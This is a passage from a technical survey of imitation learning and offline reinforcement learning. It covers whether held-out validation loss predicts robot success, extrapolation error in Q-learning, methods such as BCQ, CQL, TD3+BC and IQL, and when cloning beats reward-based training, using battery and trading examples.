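*Learning When to Stop* (2026), a more recent theoretical study of such experts, measures how poorly a class of policies fits the expert by the probability that the best policy in the class departs from the expert at least once in a run. In the example, the best policy is candidate A, and the probability is 1%. This measure suits long runs better than the average error per step, which can be tiny even when most runs contain a mistake.

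Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, show that copying an expert outside the policy class can be difficult even with a horizon of 1, where no mistake can affect a later input. The small trader is close to this case. Suppose the expert usually sizes trades with a formula that the policy can't represent, but on one day in 100 uses an equally profitable, simpler rule that the policy could copy. The learner can learn what it should do only from those days, so it may need about 100 times as much data. This difficulty is separate from the feedback gap, and shortening the runs would not remove it.

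The paper's experiments with language models support the distinction. One expert was trained by reinforcement learning from the same model as the students, so the students' network could represent its policy. Students that learned only from this expert's recorded answers matched its accuracy on number puzzles and mathematics problems, and its feedback on their own answers brought no further improvement. Students that learned from an expert whose policy their network could not represent did much worse than that expert.

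Viano and colleagues prove that a learner needs to represent only the value of each action, which can be simpler than the expert's rule, if it can question the expert in states it reaches itself. For example, a battery operator might choose between equally cheap hours according to a complicated habit that has no effect on profit. A learner that knows the value of charging in each hour could ignore the habit. With only a fixed log and no further assumptions, the amount of data needed still grows with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's possible rules. The log covers only the states the operator's habit led to, and a learner that ignores the habit soon reaches others.

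## Whether error on held-out demonstrations predicts behaviour in use

Running a policy shows directly where its mistakes lead, but each run on a robot takes minutes of someone's time, and a trial run in a hospital may be ruled out. Developers therefore often use a rule from supervised learning that doesn't require running the policy. During training they regularly save a copy of the policy, called a *checkpoint*. They calculate each checkpoint's loss on demonstrations kept out of training (the *validation loss*) and keep the checkpoint with the lowest one. In the terms used for the battery, they choose the policy with the smallest D2. This works for imitation only if a small D2 goes with a small D4 or a high return.

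Researchers have doubted for years that error on held-out demonstrations predicts behaviour in use. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) compared driving policies, mostly in simulation, and found that their squared error in predicting the expert's actions was only very weakly correlated with how well they drove. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), known as the robomimic study, ran every checkpoint in simulation to find the best one. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, or the last one, gave a success rate 10% to 100% lower than the best. *AutoEval* (2025) also found only a weak correlation between squared action error and success for five policies on a real robot.

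Experiments from 2026 help separate three explanations for why error on held-out demonstrations may not predict behaviour in use. The loss may not measure errors in actions, the held-out states may differ from those the policy reaches, and an average may hide errors in the few steps that decide the outcome.

### Four kinds of policy on one robot arm

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, used the policies from the ball-and-basket experiments described earlier. These included Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, another pretrained model, as well as ACT and π0.5, each trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations. Cowling measured the error of 82 checkpoints on 25 held-out demonstrations and compared it with the results of 930 rollouts on the real arm.

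The training losses of the four kinds are not comparable. ACT's loss is the distance between predicted and demonstrated actions. The other three learn to repair demonstrated actions that the training program has corrupted with random noise, and their loss measures how well they do so. Cowling therefore also had every policy produce actions as it would on the robot, and calculated the *action error*

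$$\frac{1}{NKJ}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\big|\hat a_{n,k,j}-a_{n,k,j}\big|$$

where N is the number of held-out frames, K is the number of steps the robot carries out before the policy looks again, and J is the number of joints, which is six.

The table gives rank correlations between action error and success. A value of −1 means lower error always goes with more success, and +1 means it always goes with less. Diffusion Policy appears twice because Cowling trained it once on the original demonstrations and once on trimmed ones, which leave out the idle moments before the operator first moves the arm.

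| Policy | All checkpoints | Range expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Checkpoints with equally many demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.95 to −0.82 | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.78 to −0.42 | −0.08 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.80 to −0.13 | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | −0.48 | −0.76 to −0.16 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | −0.23 | −0.70 to +0.29 | −0.16 |

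More demonstrations both lower the error and raise success, which could be enough to produce the correlations in the first column. To test this, Cowling simulated rollouts in which a checkpoint's chance of success depended only on how many demonstrations it was trained on. All five observed correlations lie within the simulated range. Among checkpoints trained on the same number of demonstrations, none of the correlations was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the error doesn't predict success among them, because most checkpoints had only ten rollouts. If a policy's true success rate is 70%, the rate measured over ten rollouts typically differs from it by about 14 percentage points by chance.

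Comparing different kinds of policy by their error was misleading. With 200 demonstrations, the correlation between error and success rate across the five policies was +0.90, so policies with lower error tended to succeed less. Untrimmed Diffusion Policy had the lowest error but succeeded in only 3 of its 110 rollouts across all amounts of data. With only five policies, a random order would give a correlation at least this high about 4% of the time. The errors are also not directly comparable, because errors grow with distance into the future, and ACT's error covers 100 steps while Diffusion Policy's covers 24. Only SmolVLA and π0.5 cover the same number, 50. Their errors with 200 demonstrations were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts and π0.5 in 73%.

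### Arms that never moved

Most of that difference comes from rollouts in which the arm never left its rest position. This happened in 96% of rollouts with untrimmed Diffusion Policy, 47% with SmolVLA and 9% with trimmed Diffusion Policy, but never with ACT or π0.5.

Held-out demonstrations can't reveal this failure, because the operator always moved the arm in the end. They can even favour a policy prone to it. Suppose a demonstration has 500 frames and the operator starts moving the arm in frame 30. Suppose also that a policy holds still whenever the arm is at rest, but otherwise matches the operator's action perfectly at each step. The policy is wrong only in frame 30, an error rate of 0.2%, but in use it never begins the task. The cloned cars that stopped and never drove off again failed in a similar way.

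Trimming the demonstrations raised Diffusion Policy's success from 2 in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70 in matched comparisons, but its validation results became slightly worse. The validation results from before and after trimming aren't directly comparable, because Cowling trimmed the held-out demonstrations too, but neither indicated the improvement in rollout success.

Dim light, as well as idle frames, contributed to the policy's failure to start. The room was darker during the rollouts than during the demonstrations. In a test with brighter light, the untrimmed Diffusion Policy started in 16 of 50 rollouts, compared with 2 of 50 for the same checkpoints in dim light. Held-out demonstrations recorded in the original light don't show the effect of a darker room either.

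For SmolVLA, action error correlated weakly with whether the arm started (−0.18) but strongly with success in the rollouts where it did (−0.81). Four SmolVLA policies trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different random seeds started in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts, although their errors differed by only about 1%. Once the arm is moving, it is probably in states similar to those in the demonstrations, so error measured on such states becomes relevant. Consistent with this explanation, SmolVLA and π0.5 had nearly equal errors and succeeded in 71% and 73% of the rollouts that started. However, the −0.81 correlation covers policies trained on different numbers of demonstrations, and that number alone might predict success in these rollouts just as well.

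### A loss that rises while the actions improve

Cowling also tracked validation loss through 70 training runs. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, it was lowest at the first saved checkpoint, whatever the amount of data, and then rose to between 2 and 5.3 times its initial value. Over the same period, action error stayed about level with few demonstrations and fell by up to 29% with 200. Stopping at the lowest validation loss would have ended all of these runs after a tenth of the planned training, before any of this improvement. For ACT, whose loss is itself an action error, the two measures agreed.

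Cowling attributes the contradiction to memorisation. As training goes on, the network pulls every corrupted action more strongly towards actions in the training data. The correct action in a held-out frame doesn't exactly match any of these, so many individual repairs pull strongly towards the wrong action and the loss rises. The final action, after the whole series of repairs, can still come closer to the operator's.

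The same can happen to a battery policy that gives probabilities for charging, holding and discharging. Suppose an early checkpoint gives the operator's action a probability of 0.6 in 80% of held-out hours and 0.3 in the rest, where it prefers another action. A later checkpoint gives the operator's action 0.99 in 85% of hours and 0.001 in the rest. The average logarithmic loss rises from 0.65 to 1.04, because the later checkpoint gives the operator's action almost no probability in the hours it gets wrong. But if the policy always takes its most likely action, its agreement with the operator rises from 80% to 85%.

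Cowling ran only final checkpoints on the robot, so these curves don't show that success rose along with the loss. Kripner and Straka (2026) saw both rise in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*. They trained π0.5 to move a chess king between two named squares and tested each model in 1,000 simulated trials. With 100 demonstrations, validation loss was lowest after about 2,000 training updates and more than doubled by the end of training, while success rose from zero to 10%. No model with fewer than about 4,000 updates ever succeeded, so choosing by validation loss would have selected a model that failed every trial.

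Action error would not have reliably predicted success either. After about 79,000 updates, it was between 22 and 24 millimetres for all five dataset sizes, from 100 to 10,000 demonstrations, while the success rate ranged from 8% to 48%.

Kripner and Straka found that comparing checkpoints from the middle of a run can also mislead. The learning rate sets the size of each training update, and the policy's performance fluctuates while the rate is high. One checkpoint trained on 10,000 demonstrations succeeded in 29% of trials. Continuing its training for the last tenth of the planned updates, with the learning rate falling to zero, raised this to 60%. The same amount of further training at a constant rate raised it to only 49%. They trained each configuration once, so some of these differences may be due to chance in training.

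Other studies disagree about which measure is better. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared policies of several designs trained on the same 7,000 hours of robot data. Action error on held-out demonstrations was the best predictor of success on the real robot. Training loss also predicted success, but validation loss did not do so significantly. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) found that validation loss was the better predictor in eight simulated tasks. Its average correlation with success was 0.52, against −0.22 for squared action error, where a positive value means that policies with lower error tended to succeed more. Both figures are very uncertain. The studies may differ because Kim and colleagues ranked checkpoints from the same training run, while Allshire and colleagues also compared different designs.

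Training loss is useful only for comparing policies trained on the same data. A network can fit 12 demonstrations almost perfectly, so in Cowling's experiments, policies trained on fewer demonstrations had lower training loss even though they performed worse.

### States that the demonstrations leave out

Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, studied these effects in OCBench, a collection of 28 simulated robot tasks. The expert is a program that imitates human operators. It follows smooth plans, varies its speed and strategy, and sometimes makes a mistake and recovers. It can also supply new demonstrations throughout training, so Park and Levine could rule out a shortage of data as the cause of a failure.

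With fixed logs of 10,000 and 30,000 demonstrations, success in two tasks generally did not fall as validation loss kept growing, and it was much higher at the end of training than when validation loss was lowest. A larger log sometimes made the policy worse. In one task, policies trained on 10,000 demonstrations did better than policies trained on 50,000 from the same program, and in another, 10,000 did better than 30,000. The differences were small but statistically significant. More demonstrations generally helped in the robot arm and chess experiments, so this is an exception, but differences in the quality of the demonstrations can't explain it.

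Park and Levine considered three hypotheses:

- **The loss is the wrong measure.** Squared action error did follow success more closely than the loss. But it levelled off after 200,000 updates while success kept rising, and it did not explain why larger logs did worse. This hypothesis is at best part of the answer.
- **The network is too small for the larger log.** Networks four times as large, with 540 million parameters, showed the same reversal, so limited size alone can't explain it.
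- **Overfitting keeps the policy in familiar states.** An overfitted policy may follow the most similar recorded demonstration more closely and so make fewer excursions into unfamiliar states. This fits the success of the lookup table that He and Liu built, but Park and Levine did not test it directly.

Another of their experiments is the clearest evidence that the choice of states matters. They trained policies on endless new demonstrations and changed only the scale of the inputs, for example by multiplying all position coordinates by 0.1 or 10. The policies received the same information and had almost identical training and validation errors, but their success rates differed greatly.

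Park and Levine then ran the policies in one of the tasks and had the expert program make a new plan in each state the policies reached. The squared difference between the policy's action and the expert's, which corresponds to D4, predicted success better than error on held-out demonstrations did. However, this squared difference still counts a good action as an error if the expert chooses a different good one.

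Held-out error also did not predict success when past states were added to the inputs. Policies that received the previous 24 states had a lower loss and a lower action error than policies that received only the current one, but they succeeded less often. Overfitting can't be the reason, since the demonstrations never repeated. The policies may have suffered from causal confusion, or the longer input may offer more ways for a state to be unfamiliar, and the experiment does not distinguish the two. But history can also help. In the robomimic study, a cloned policy with memory succeeded in 82% of runs on a simulated task called Square when working from camera images, compared with 62% for one without.

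### A few decisive steps

An average error can also mislead in states that the policy does reach. Kim and colleagues added random noise to the actions of a single trained policy that had to put a lid on a box. One version had a little noise throughout, and the other had more noise but only at critical moments, such as when the robot aligned the lid. Both versions changed the average squared error by about 2.5%. In 50 runs from the same starting positions, success fell by 4 percentage points in the first version and by 40 in the second.

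*Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to improve the error measure. A model that interprets video marks the decisive parts of each held-out demonstration, such as a grasp, and the error counts only those parts. Across 27 simulated policies, this strengthened the rank correlation between error and success from −0.61 to −0.78. Smoothing the policy's actions as the robot would in use, and tolerating small differences in timing, brought it to −0.87. The policy with the lowest ordinary error succeeded 42.5 percentage points less often than the best policy, which had the lowest error on the full measure.

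The measure worked less well on real robots when different people had recorded the training and validation demonstrations. In one such test, pulling out a plug in unfamiliar surroundings, the correlation was +0.48, when it should have been negative. The change of operator may not be the only reason, because these tests also involved different tasks.

Kim and colleagues instead score every step of a held-out demonstration. The score p is 1 if the policy's action is within the range by which the expert's own actions differ in similar states, and lower if it is further away. The score of a demonstration with T steps is

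$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\;\prod_{u=1}^{t} p_u$$

so a large error also reduces the weight of everything that follows. If one step in ten has a score of 0.5 and the others have 1, the total is 0.55 when the bad step is the second and 0.95 when it is the last. This takes some account of the fact that, after an early mistake, the policy would no longer be in the recorded states.

In the eight simulated tasks, the score's correlation with success was 0.83 with settings chosen for each task. Using the same settings for all tasks lowered the correlation, averaged over several kinds of validation data, from 0.80 to 0.69. The range of the expert's actions is also only a substitute for knowing which errors the policy could correct.

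### Choosing a policy without rollouts

Nearly all of this evidence comes from robot arms handling objects. Cowling used one task and one arm, and Park and Levine trained only two copies of most policies. The held-out demonstrations generally came from the same period as the training data, so the correlations are for D2. They don't show how well D3, the error on a later period, predicts a policy's behaviour in that period.

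Held-out error may be more informative where the policy hardly affects its own inputs. The small trader that sees only market prices, for example, always faces the same states as its expert. The other two explanations still apply, since its held-out loss may rise while its trades improve, and a few trades may account for most of the profit.

A company that can't run its candidate policies should compare the actions they would take rather than their training losses. It can stop training when held-out action error stops falling, and should let the learning rate decay to zero before comparing checkpoints. For the battery, it should calculate the error separately for hours when the operator starts or stops charging and for hours with extreme prices, because the many uneventful hours would otherwise dominate the average.

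The company also has to construct the situations that its demonstrations leave out. Cowling proposes showing a robot policy the opening frames of held-out demonstrations, with the arm still at rest, and checking whether its actions would move the arm within a second. Nobody has yet shown that this check predicts which arms will start moving in use. For the battery, the company could give the policy charge levels that the operator never had at a given hour and ask the operator to judge its choices. A hospital could ask clinicians to judge a policy's choices for invented patients.

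A good simulator, if one exists, predicts behaviour in use better than any of these checks. Allshire and colleagues compared the simulated and real success of 12 checkpoints and found a correlation of 0.85, or 0.91 when they gave credit for partial progress.

If there is no simulator but the log contains rewards, off-policy evaluation is another option. In *A Strong Baseline for Batch Imitation Learning*, Smith, Maystre and colleagues (2023) first adjust the evaluation method on at least two policies of known quality until it estimates their values correctly and distinguishes between them. They then use the same settings to choose among new policies. The energy company could do this if it knew how much two earlier operating rules had earned. The method may still fail for a new policy that behaves very differently from the known ones.

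The company should train each candidate several times from different random seeds. If two candidates' held-out errors differ no more than those of retrained copies of the same policy, the company should not use error to choose between them. A candidate with far higher error than all the others is more likely to have a fault in its data or training, and the company can reject it without a rollout.

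## Reinforcement learning from logged data

When a policy trained by batch reinforcement learning departs from the expert, the departure may be an improvement or a mistake. Suppose the policy holds the battery's charge at five o'clock on a winter evening, when the operator would sell. If the operator held on many similar evenings and earned more by selling at six, holding is probably the better action. If the operator never held at that hour, the policy's choice depends entirely on a network's estimate of what holding would have earned, which may be far too high.

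### How untried actions come to look valuable

Many batch methods build on Q-learning, which estimates Q(s, a), the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and the best actions afterwards. Each row of the log supplies a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. Training moves Q(s, a) towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards get a little less weight. The log contains s, a, r and s′, but the maximum covers every action a′ possible in s′, including actions the expert never took there.

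Suppose the battery is full at six and the operator always sells at that point for €200. Holding would be worth only €120, because prices fall later in the evening, but the log has no example of holding. If the network estimates the value of holding at €230, every earlier action that leads to a full battery at six is overvalued by €30. If it estimates the value at €60, the maximum is still €200, so the error does no harm.

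Errors in the two directions therefore don't cancel out. Take a state with ten untried actions, all truly worth 0, whose estimates have independent errors with a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The highest of the ten estimates is about 1.54 on average, so the state looks worth 1.54. With γ = 0.99, the action that led to this state inherits an error of 1.52, and an action 24 steps earlier still inherits 1.21. If each of 24 consecutive states has ten such actions, all leading to the next state, every state adds a new error to the one it inherits:

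$$1.54\,(1 + 0.99 + \dots + 0.99^{23}) \approx 33$$

The first state then has an estimated value of 33, although the true value of everything in the sequence is zero. With 100 untried actions per state instead of ten, the average maximum would be 2.51 instead of 1.54.

A learner that controls the battery would soon try the overrated action, see its true result and correct the estimate. A batch learner can't do this, so the error remains.

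### Same data, worse results

In the 2010s, many researchers expected Q-learning methods to work on data collected by any policy, because the training target doesn't depend on who chose the recorded actions. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup tested this in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2019), using simulated robots, including a one-legged hopping robot. They trained DDPG, a relative of Q-learning for continuous actions, on three kinds of log without letting it control the robot.

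The first log contained a million steps from a separate DDPG agent that had added a lot of random noise to its actions, so it covered many situations. In the second test, two agents trained simultaneously on the same data, but only one of them controlled the robot. The third log came from a fully trained agent acting as the expert. The batch learner did much worse than the agent that had collected the data in all three tests, and in the second test this happened in every trial. With the expert's data, the learner soon chose actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

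Fujimoto and colleagues call the cause *extrapolation error*, the error in a value estimate for states and actions that the log doesn't cover. They add that the estimate can be wrong even when the log contains the action, if it has too few examples of the action's random outcomes.

### BCQ: choosing among likely actions

Their remedy, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), considers only actions similar to those in the log. One network learns to imitate the expert and generates n candidate actions for the current state. A second network can shift each candidate by at most Φ to raise its estimated value. BCQ then chooses the candidate with the highest estimate. It also limits the maximum in the training target in a similar way.

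With n = 1 and Φ = 0, BCQ is a form of behaviour cloning. As n and Φ grow, it approaches ordinary Q-learning. Suppose the operator discharges 1% of the time in some state, and the network greatly overestimates the value of discharging there. With Φ = 0, BCQ discharges whenever discharging is among the n candidates, which happens 1% of the time for n = 1, 10% for n = 10 and 63% for n = 100.

BCQ matched or beat the agent that had collected the data in every task, but plain cloning was the best method on pure expert data. BCQ's advantage was clearest on a log of 100,000 steps in which the expert acted at random 30% of the time and with added noise otherwise. On that log, BCQ did much better than both the noisy expert and the clone.

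### Conservative Q-learning: lowering unsupported values

Conservative Q-learning leaves the choice of actions open but changes their values. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual squared error. With a for the recorded action and y for the target, a common version is

$$\min_Q\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)} - Q(s,a)\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big]$$

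The sum covers all actions b, so the penalty lowers high values and raises the value of the recorded action. Suppose the estimates are 2 for charging, 2 for holding and 5 for discharging, and the operator charged. The penalty lowers the estimate for discharging with a strength of 0.91α and the estimate for holding with 0.05α, and it raises the estimate for charging with 0.95α. The squared error keeps the value of charging close to its target. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the squared error doesn't do this for unrecorded actions, so the penalty mostly lowers their values.

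The penalty is also a cloning objective. If a policy chooses each action with probability proportional to e^Q, the expression in the first brackets is the negative log-probability of the recorded action, which behaviour cloning minimises. A large α therefore makes this policy imitate the expert more closely, and α = 0 gives ordinary Q-learning.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the estimated value of the policy is no higher than its true value if α is large enough. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that this holds for the average over the policy's actions, not for each action. The estimated value of an action that the expert often took can still be too high.

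Technical details also affect performance. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that one choice, a function that keeps the policy's actions within their limits, accounted for 17% of the method's performance. A company can't easily find out which details matter for its own problem if it can't run its policies.

### TD3+BC: a cloning term in the policy

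Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, made a smaller change to an existing method called TD3. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2\big]$$

The first term rewards a high estimated value and the second penalises distance from the recorded action. Setting λ = 0 gives behaviour cloning, and a larger λ lets the policy move further from the recorded actions.

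Suppose the operator charges at 0.5, where 1 is full power, and the estimated value rises by g per unit of power. The best action is then 0.5 + λg/2. For g = 1, the policy charges at 0.6 if λ is 0.2 and at full power if λ is 1. The policy would make the same changes if the slope g were an estimation error. *Improving TD3-BC* (2022) describes the resulting difficulty of finding a balance that stops overestimation but still allows the policy to improve on the data.

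If the operator sometimes charges and sometimes discharges in the same state, the squared distance pulls the policy towards doing nothing, as in cloning with squared error.

Fujimoto and Gu also found that every batch method they tested produced unreliable policies. The worst of ten test runs was often far below the average, and performance changed considerably between checkpoints near the end of training. Policies trained by controlling the robot showed much less of either problem.

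### Implicit Q-learning: using only recorded actions

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid estimating unrecorded actions during training altogether. Their method learns a second function, V(s), which summarises the values of the actions that the log contains for a state, and uses it in place of the maximum:

$$\min_V\; \mathbb{E}\big[w\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))^2\big], \qquad y = r + \gamma V(s')$$

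The weight w is τ if the action's value is above V(s) and 1 − τ if it is below. With τ = 0.5, V(s) is the ordinary average. Suppose the operator charges in 80% of cases and holds in 20%, where charging is worth 0 and holding is worth 10. V(s) is then 2 for τ = 0.5, 6.9 for τ = 0.9 and 9.6 for τ = 0.99, so it approaches the value of the best recorded action as τ approaches 1.

The policy comes from weighted behaviour cloning, in which each recorded action counts in proportion to

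$$e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$$

With β = 0, the policy holds 20% of the time, as the operator does. This rises to 40% with β = 0.1 and 97% with β = 0.5.

A recorded action can still be overrated. If the operator held only twice and prices happened to jump both times, holding will look better than it is. Values of τ close to 1 worsen this by giving such lucky rows more weight.

A policy can earn more than the operator did on any recorded day by combining actions from different days. Suppose that on two days with identical prices, the operator's battery is full at ten in the morning. On one day the operator bought at €40 during the night and sold at €90 at noon, earning €50. On the other, the operator bought at €100 at nine and sold at €200 in the evening, earning €100. Buying at night and selling in the evening would earn €160, but cloning only the more profitable day would earn €100. Kostrikov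 and colleagues found that methods without repeated value updates did very poorly in simulated mazes, where the policy has to combine parts of several poor runs in this way.

### When the values are good enough

*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) tested whether inaccurate value estimates are the main limit on batch reinforcement learning, as researchers had long assumed. The study used 15,488 training runs in eight simulated robot environments and varied the amount of data for learning values separately from the amount for learning the policy.

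How the policy used the values often mattered more than how it learned them. A policy that maximises value with a cloning term, as in TD3+BC, matched or beat weighted cloning in 15 of 16 comparisons. In one walking task where both methods used values from implicit Q-learning, it scored 191 and weighted cloning scored 99. Weighted cloning can only mix recorded actions, and a few rows with very large weights can dominate its training, which leads to overfitting.

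Park and colleagues then measured the squared distance between a policy's actions and those of a near-optimal policy on three sets of states: the training data, held-out data from the same source, and states that the policy itself reached. These correspond to the states of D1, D2 and D4, except that there was no later period. They let policies trained on six logs continue learning by controlling the robot. In many of the tasks, the return rose and the error fell on the states the policy reached, while the error on both sets of recorded states hardly changed. The original policies had therefore learned about as much as they could on familiar states. Poor generalisation to the states they met in use held them back, and it limits clones as well.

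More varied data helped even when the recorded actions were worse. In one maze task with ten million steps of data, adding strong noise to the data-collecting agent's actions raised the score from 65 to 97. With 100,000 steps, the same noise did not improve the score.

### Driving: rewards against cloning

In *From Imitation to Optimization*, Guillen-Perez (2025) compared cloning with conservative Q-learning on human driving data from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains nine-second scenes of real traffic. Both policies used the same kind of network. Only conservative Q-learning used a reward, which favoured progress along the route and penalised short times to collision and uncomfortable manoeuvres. The table gives results for 1,000 new scenes in a simulator.

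| Result | Best cloned policy | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.3% | 54.4% |
| Collision | 31.1% | 4.1% |
| Left the road | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The difference is large, and it fits the idea that a policy that has learned how bad a near-collision is can correct small mistakes before they grow. However, the clone had overfitted, judging by its training and validation losses, so a better clone might have reduced the gap. In over 40% of scenes, the policy trained with rewards neither crashed nor left the road but still failed. Both policies received ten points from the human driver's future path as their route, which made the task easier than real driving. The new scenes came from the same collection as the training scenes, so the comparison doesn't cover a later period. It also doesn't include how closely either policy matched the human drivers.

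### Why recorded actions are not safe in a new period

BCQ, conservative Q-learning, TD3+BC and implicit Q-learning all protect against actions that the log doesn't support, but not against a change in the outcomes of the recorded actions. For instance, when the ageing battery starts to lose more energy, buying at €80 and selling at €100 turns from a gain into a loss. The log still supports this trade well, so a policy with any of these safeguards will keep making it. More data from the first two years would only make the outdated estimate more precise.

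New states are a separate problem. If negative prices first appear in the third year, the earlier log contains no actions at negative prices for the policy to stay close to. BCQ's imitating network has to extrapolate, as a cloned policy does. Conservative Q-learning applies its penalty only in recorded states, and Kumar and colleagues note that the policy may still face different states when deployed.

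In share trading, this second problem occurs almost alone. A program can use recorded prices to calculate a small trader's profit from any trade, including trades that nobody made. Actions missing from the log therefore matter little, but the log still contains only one history of the market.

Yuan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *MetaTrader*, tested policies in this setting. They trained on daily prices from 2011 to 2018 and tested from April 2019 to April 2022, after trading costs, on 88 Chinese and 86 US shares. Their method, MetaTrader, also trains on altered markets. It reverses the day's change for the shares that rose most, reverses longer trends, or keeps only every fourth day. In a simplified form, its value target is the worst result over the real next day (k = 0) and three altered versions of it:

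$$y = \min_{k=0,\dots,3}\big[\,r_k + \gamma\,Q(s'_k, a'_k)\,\big]$$

| Policy | Return, Chinese shares | Sharpe ratio | Return, US shares | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share index | 8% | 0.23 | 99% | 0.98 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 64% | 0.75 | 77% | 0.76 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 102% | 0.94 | 92% | 0.87 |
| MetaTrader | 144% | 1.35 | 130% | 1.11 |

Conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning both beat the Chinese index but not the US one. Yuan and colleagues attribute the US result to the shift between the training and test markets. This is plausible, but they report no results on unseen data from the training years, so the size of the decline is unknown. The comparison with the indices may also make all the policies look better than they are, because the dataset includes only shares with nearly complete price records.

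Recent data helped more than altered data. When MetaTrader adjusted its policy after each test year using that year's prices, its return rose to 184% on the Chinese shares and 158% on the US shares. A version that made the same adjustments but never trained on altered prices still earned 166% on the Chinese shares. Altered prices helped in the initial training, but including them in the yearly adjustments reduced the return on the Chinese shares to 84%.

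### Policies that keep learning

Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a policy learned from logged data should often be treated as a starting point rather than a final policy. Too much caution is a drawback if the policy will keep learning in use, because it may never collect the data to show that an action it almost never takes is a good one. They want such policies to keep a memory of what has happened, try uncertain actions and correct themselves.

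Suppose the log doesn't show whether a new way of running the battery would gain €20 or lose €10 a day, and both are equally likely. A cautious policy never tries it and gains nothing. A policy that always uses it gains €500 on average over 100 days. A policy that tries it once and continues only if it works gains

$$0.5 \times 100 \times 20 - 0.5 \times 10 = €995$$

on average. Ni and colleagues describe a general version of this idea, in which the policy keeps several possible models of the world that fit the log and changes their probabilities as new evidence arrives.

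The paper argues a position and reports no new experiments. It acknowledges that overestimated values return when a method becomes less cautious, and that this is still a major problem. It also discusses the opposing view that caution should come first, especially where mistakes are dangerous. If a company wants to reproduce its operator's decisions, a policy that tries uncertain actions departs from that goal by design. A policy with memory could still help the company if it learned how the operator responds to changed conditions.

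### When to clone and when to use rewards

Cloning is the better choice if the aim is to match the expert, because training on rewards only pushes the policy away from the expert's behaviour. Cloning is also hard to outperform when the expert is good and consistent, as in the BCQ experiments. It generalised better to new game levels in the study by Mediratta and colleagues. Park and colleagues cite results in which collecting more expert data for cloning worked better than batch reinforcement learning. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) recommends always including a clone as a baseline.

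Rewards help most when the log mixes good and bad decisions in similar states. *Expert or not?* (2025) notes that cloning can do poorly on such data, while batch reinforcement learning can combine the useful parts. Rewards also help when a few mistakes are much worse than the rest, as in driving. But rewards can't remove every difficulty of copying from a log, and the exponential lower bound for some continuous systems holds with or without them.

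The recorded reward also has to include everything that matters. If the company leaves out battery wear, the reward gives a policy trained on it no incentive to spare the battery, whereas a clone will copy the operator's restraint even without a record of the reason for it.

### Judging a departure from the log alone

Off-policy evaluation can estimate the return of a policy that stays close to the expert, but it becomes unreliable when the policy departs further. The company can learn more by looking at the states where the policy and the operator choose different actions.

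The company should start by training a clone on the same rows with a similar network. Suppose the clone disagrees with the operator in 4% of training hours and 21% of later ones, while the policy trained on rewards disagrees in 14% and 30%. The policy's extra 10 points in the training hours probably come from its value estimates, whether right or wrong. Its disagreement then rises by 16 points, about as much as the clone's 17, which looks like ordinary drift. If it had risen to 45%, the company should suspect that the value estimates are failing in new states, although the policy might also be responding well to new prices.

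For each common type of departure, the company can then check whether the operator ever did the same. Suppose the log has 200 similar evenings on which the operator sold at five 150 times and held 50 times. If the operator earned €12 more on average after holding, with a standard error of €5, the log gives some support for the policy's choice to hold. But the operator may have held only after a phone call from the grid company, and the call could then explain the extra income. Repeating the comparison on the third year's log would show whether holding still earned more.

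The company should choose departures from the expert's actions using one part of the log and evaluate them on another. In the example with ten worthless actions, the highest estimate averages 1.54, but a second estimate of the same action with independent errors would average 0. Splitting the log helps less with actions missing from both parts, because two similar networks may make the same extrapolation errors. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the second estimate would still average 1.23.

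If the expert never took the action in any similar state, the log can't show whether it is better than the expert's choice. The energy company can test the action on its simulated battery. A hospital without a trustworthy simulator should keep to the clinicians' choice unless it can test the alternative in a proper trial.

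## Ways to reduce drift caused by the policy's own actions

Once the policy controls the battery, it will reach charge levels that the operator never reached, and the log has no examples of what to do there. Remedies can keep the policy closer to the recorded states or add examples from outside them. Some need only the log, while others need additional data, a model of how the system responds, a different way of recording demonstrations, or an expert who can still answer questions. Regularisation and retraining on recent data mainly reduce drift from other causes, although any policy that makes fewer mistakes also reaches fewer unfamiliar states.

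### Action chunking

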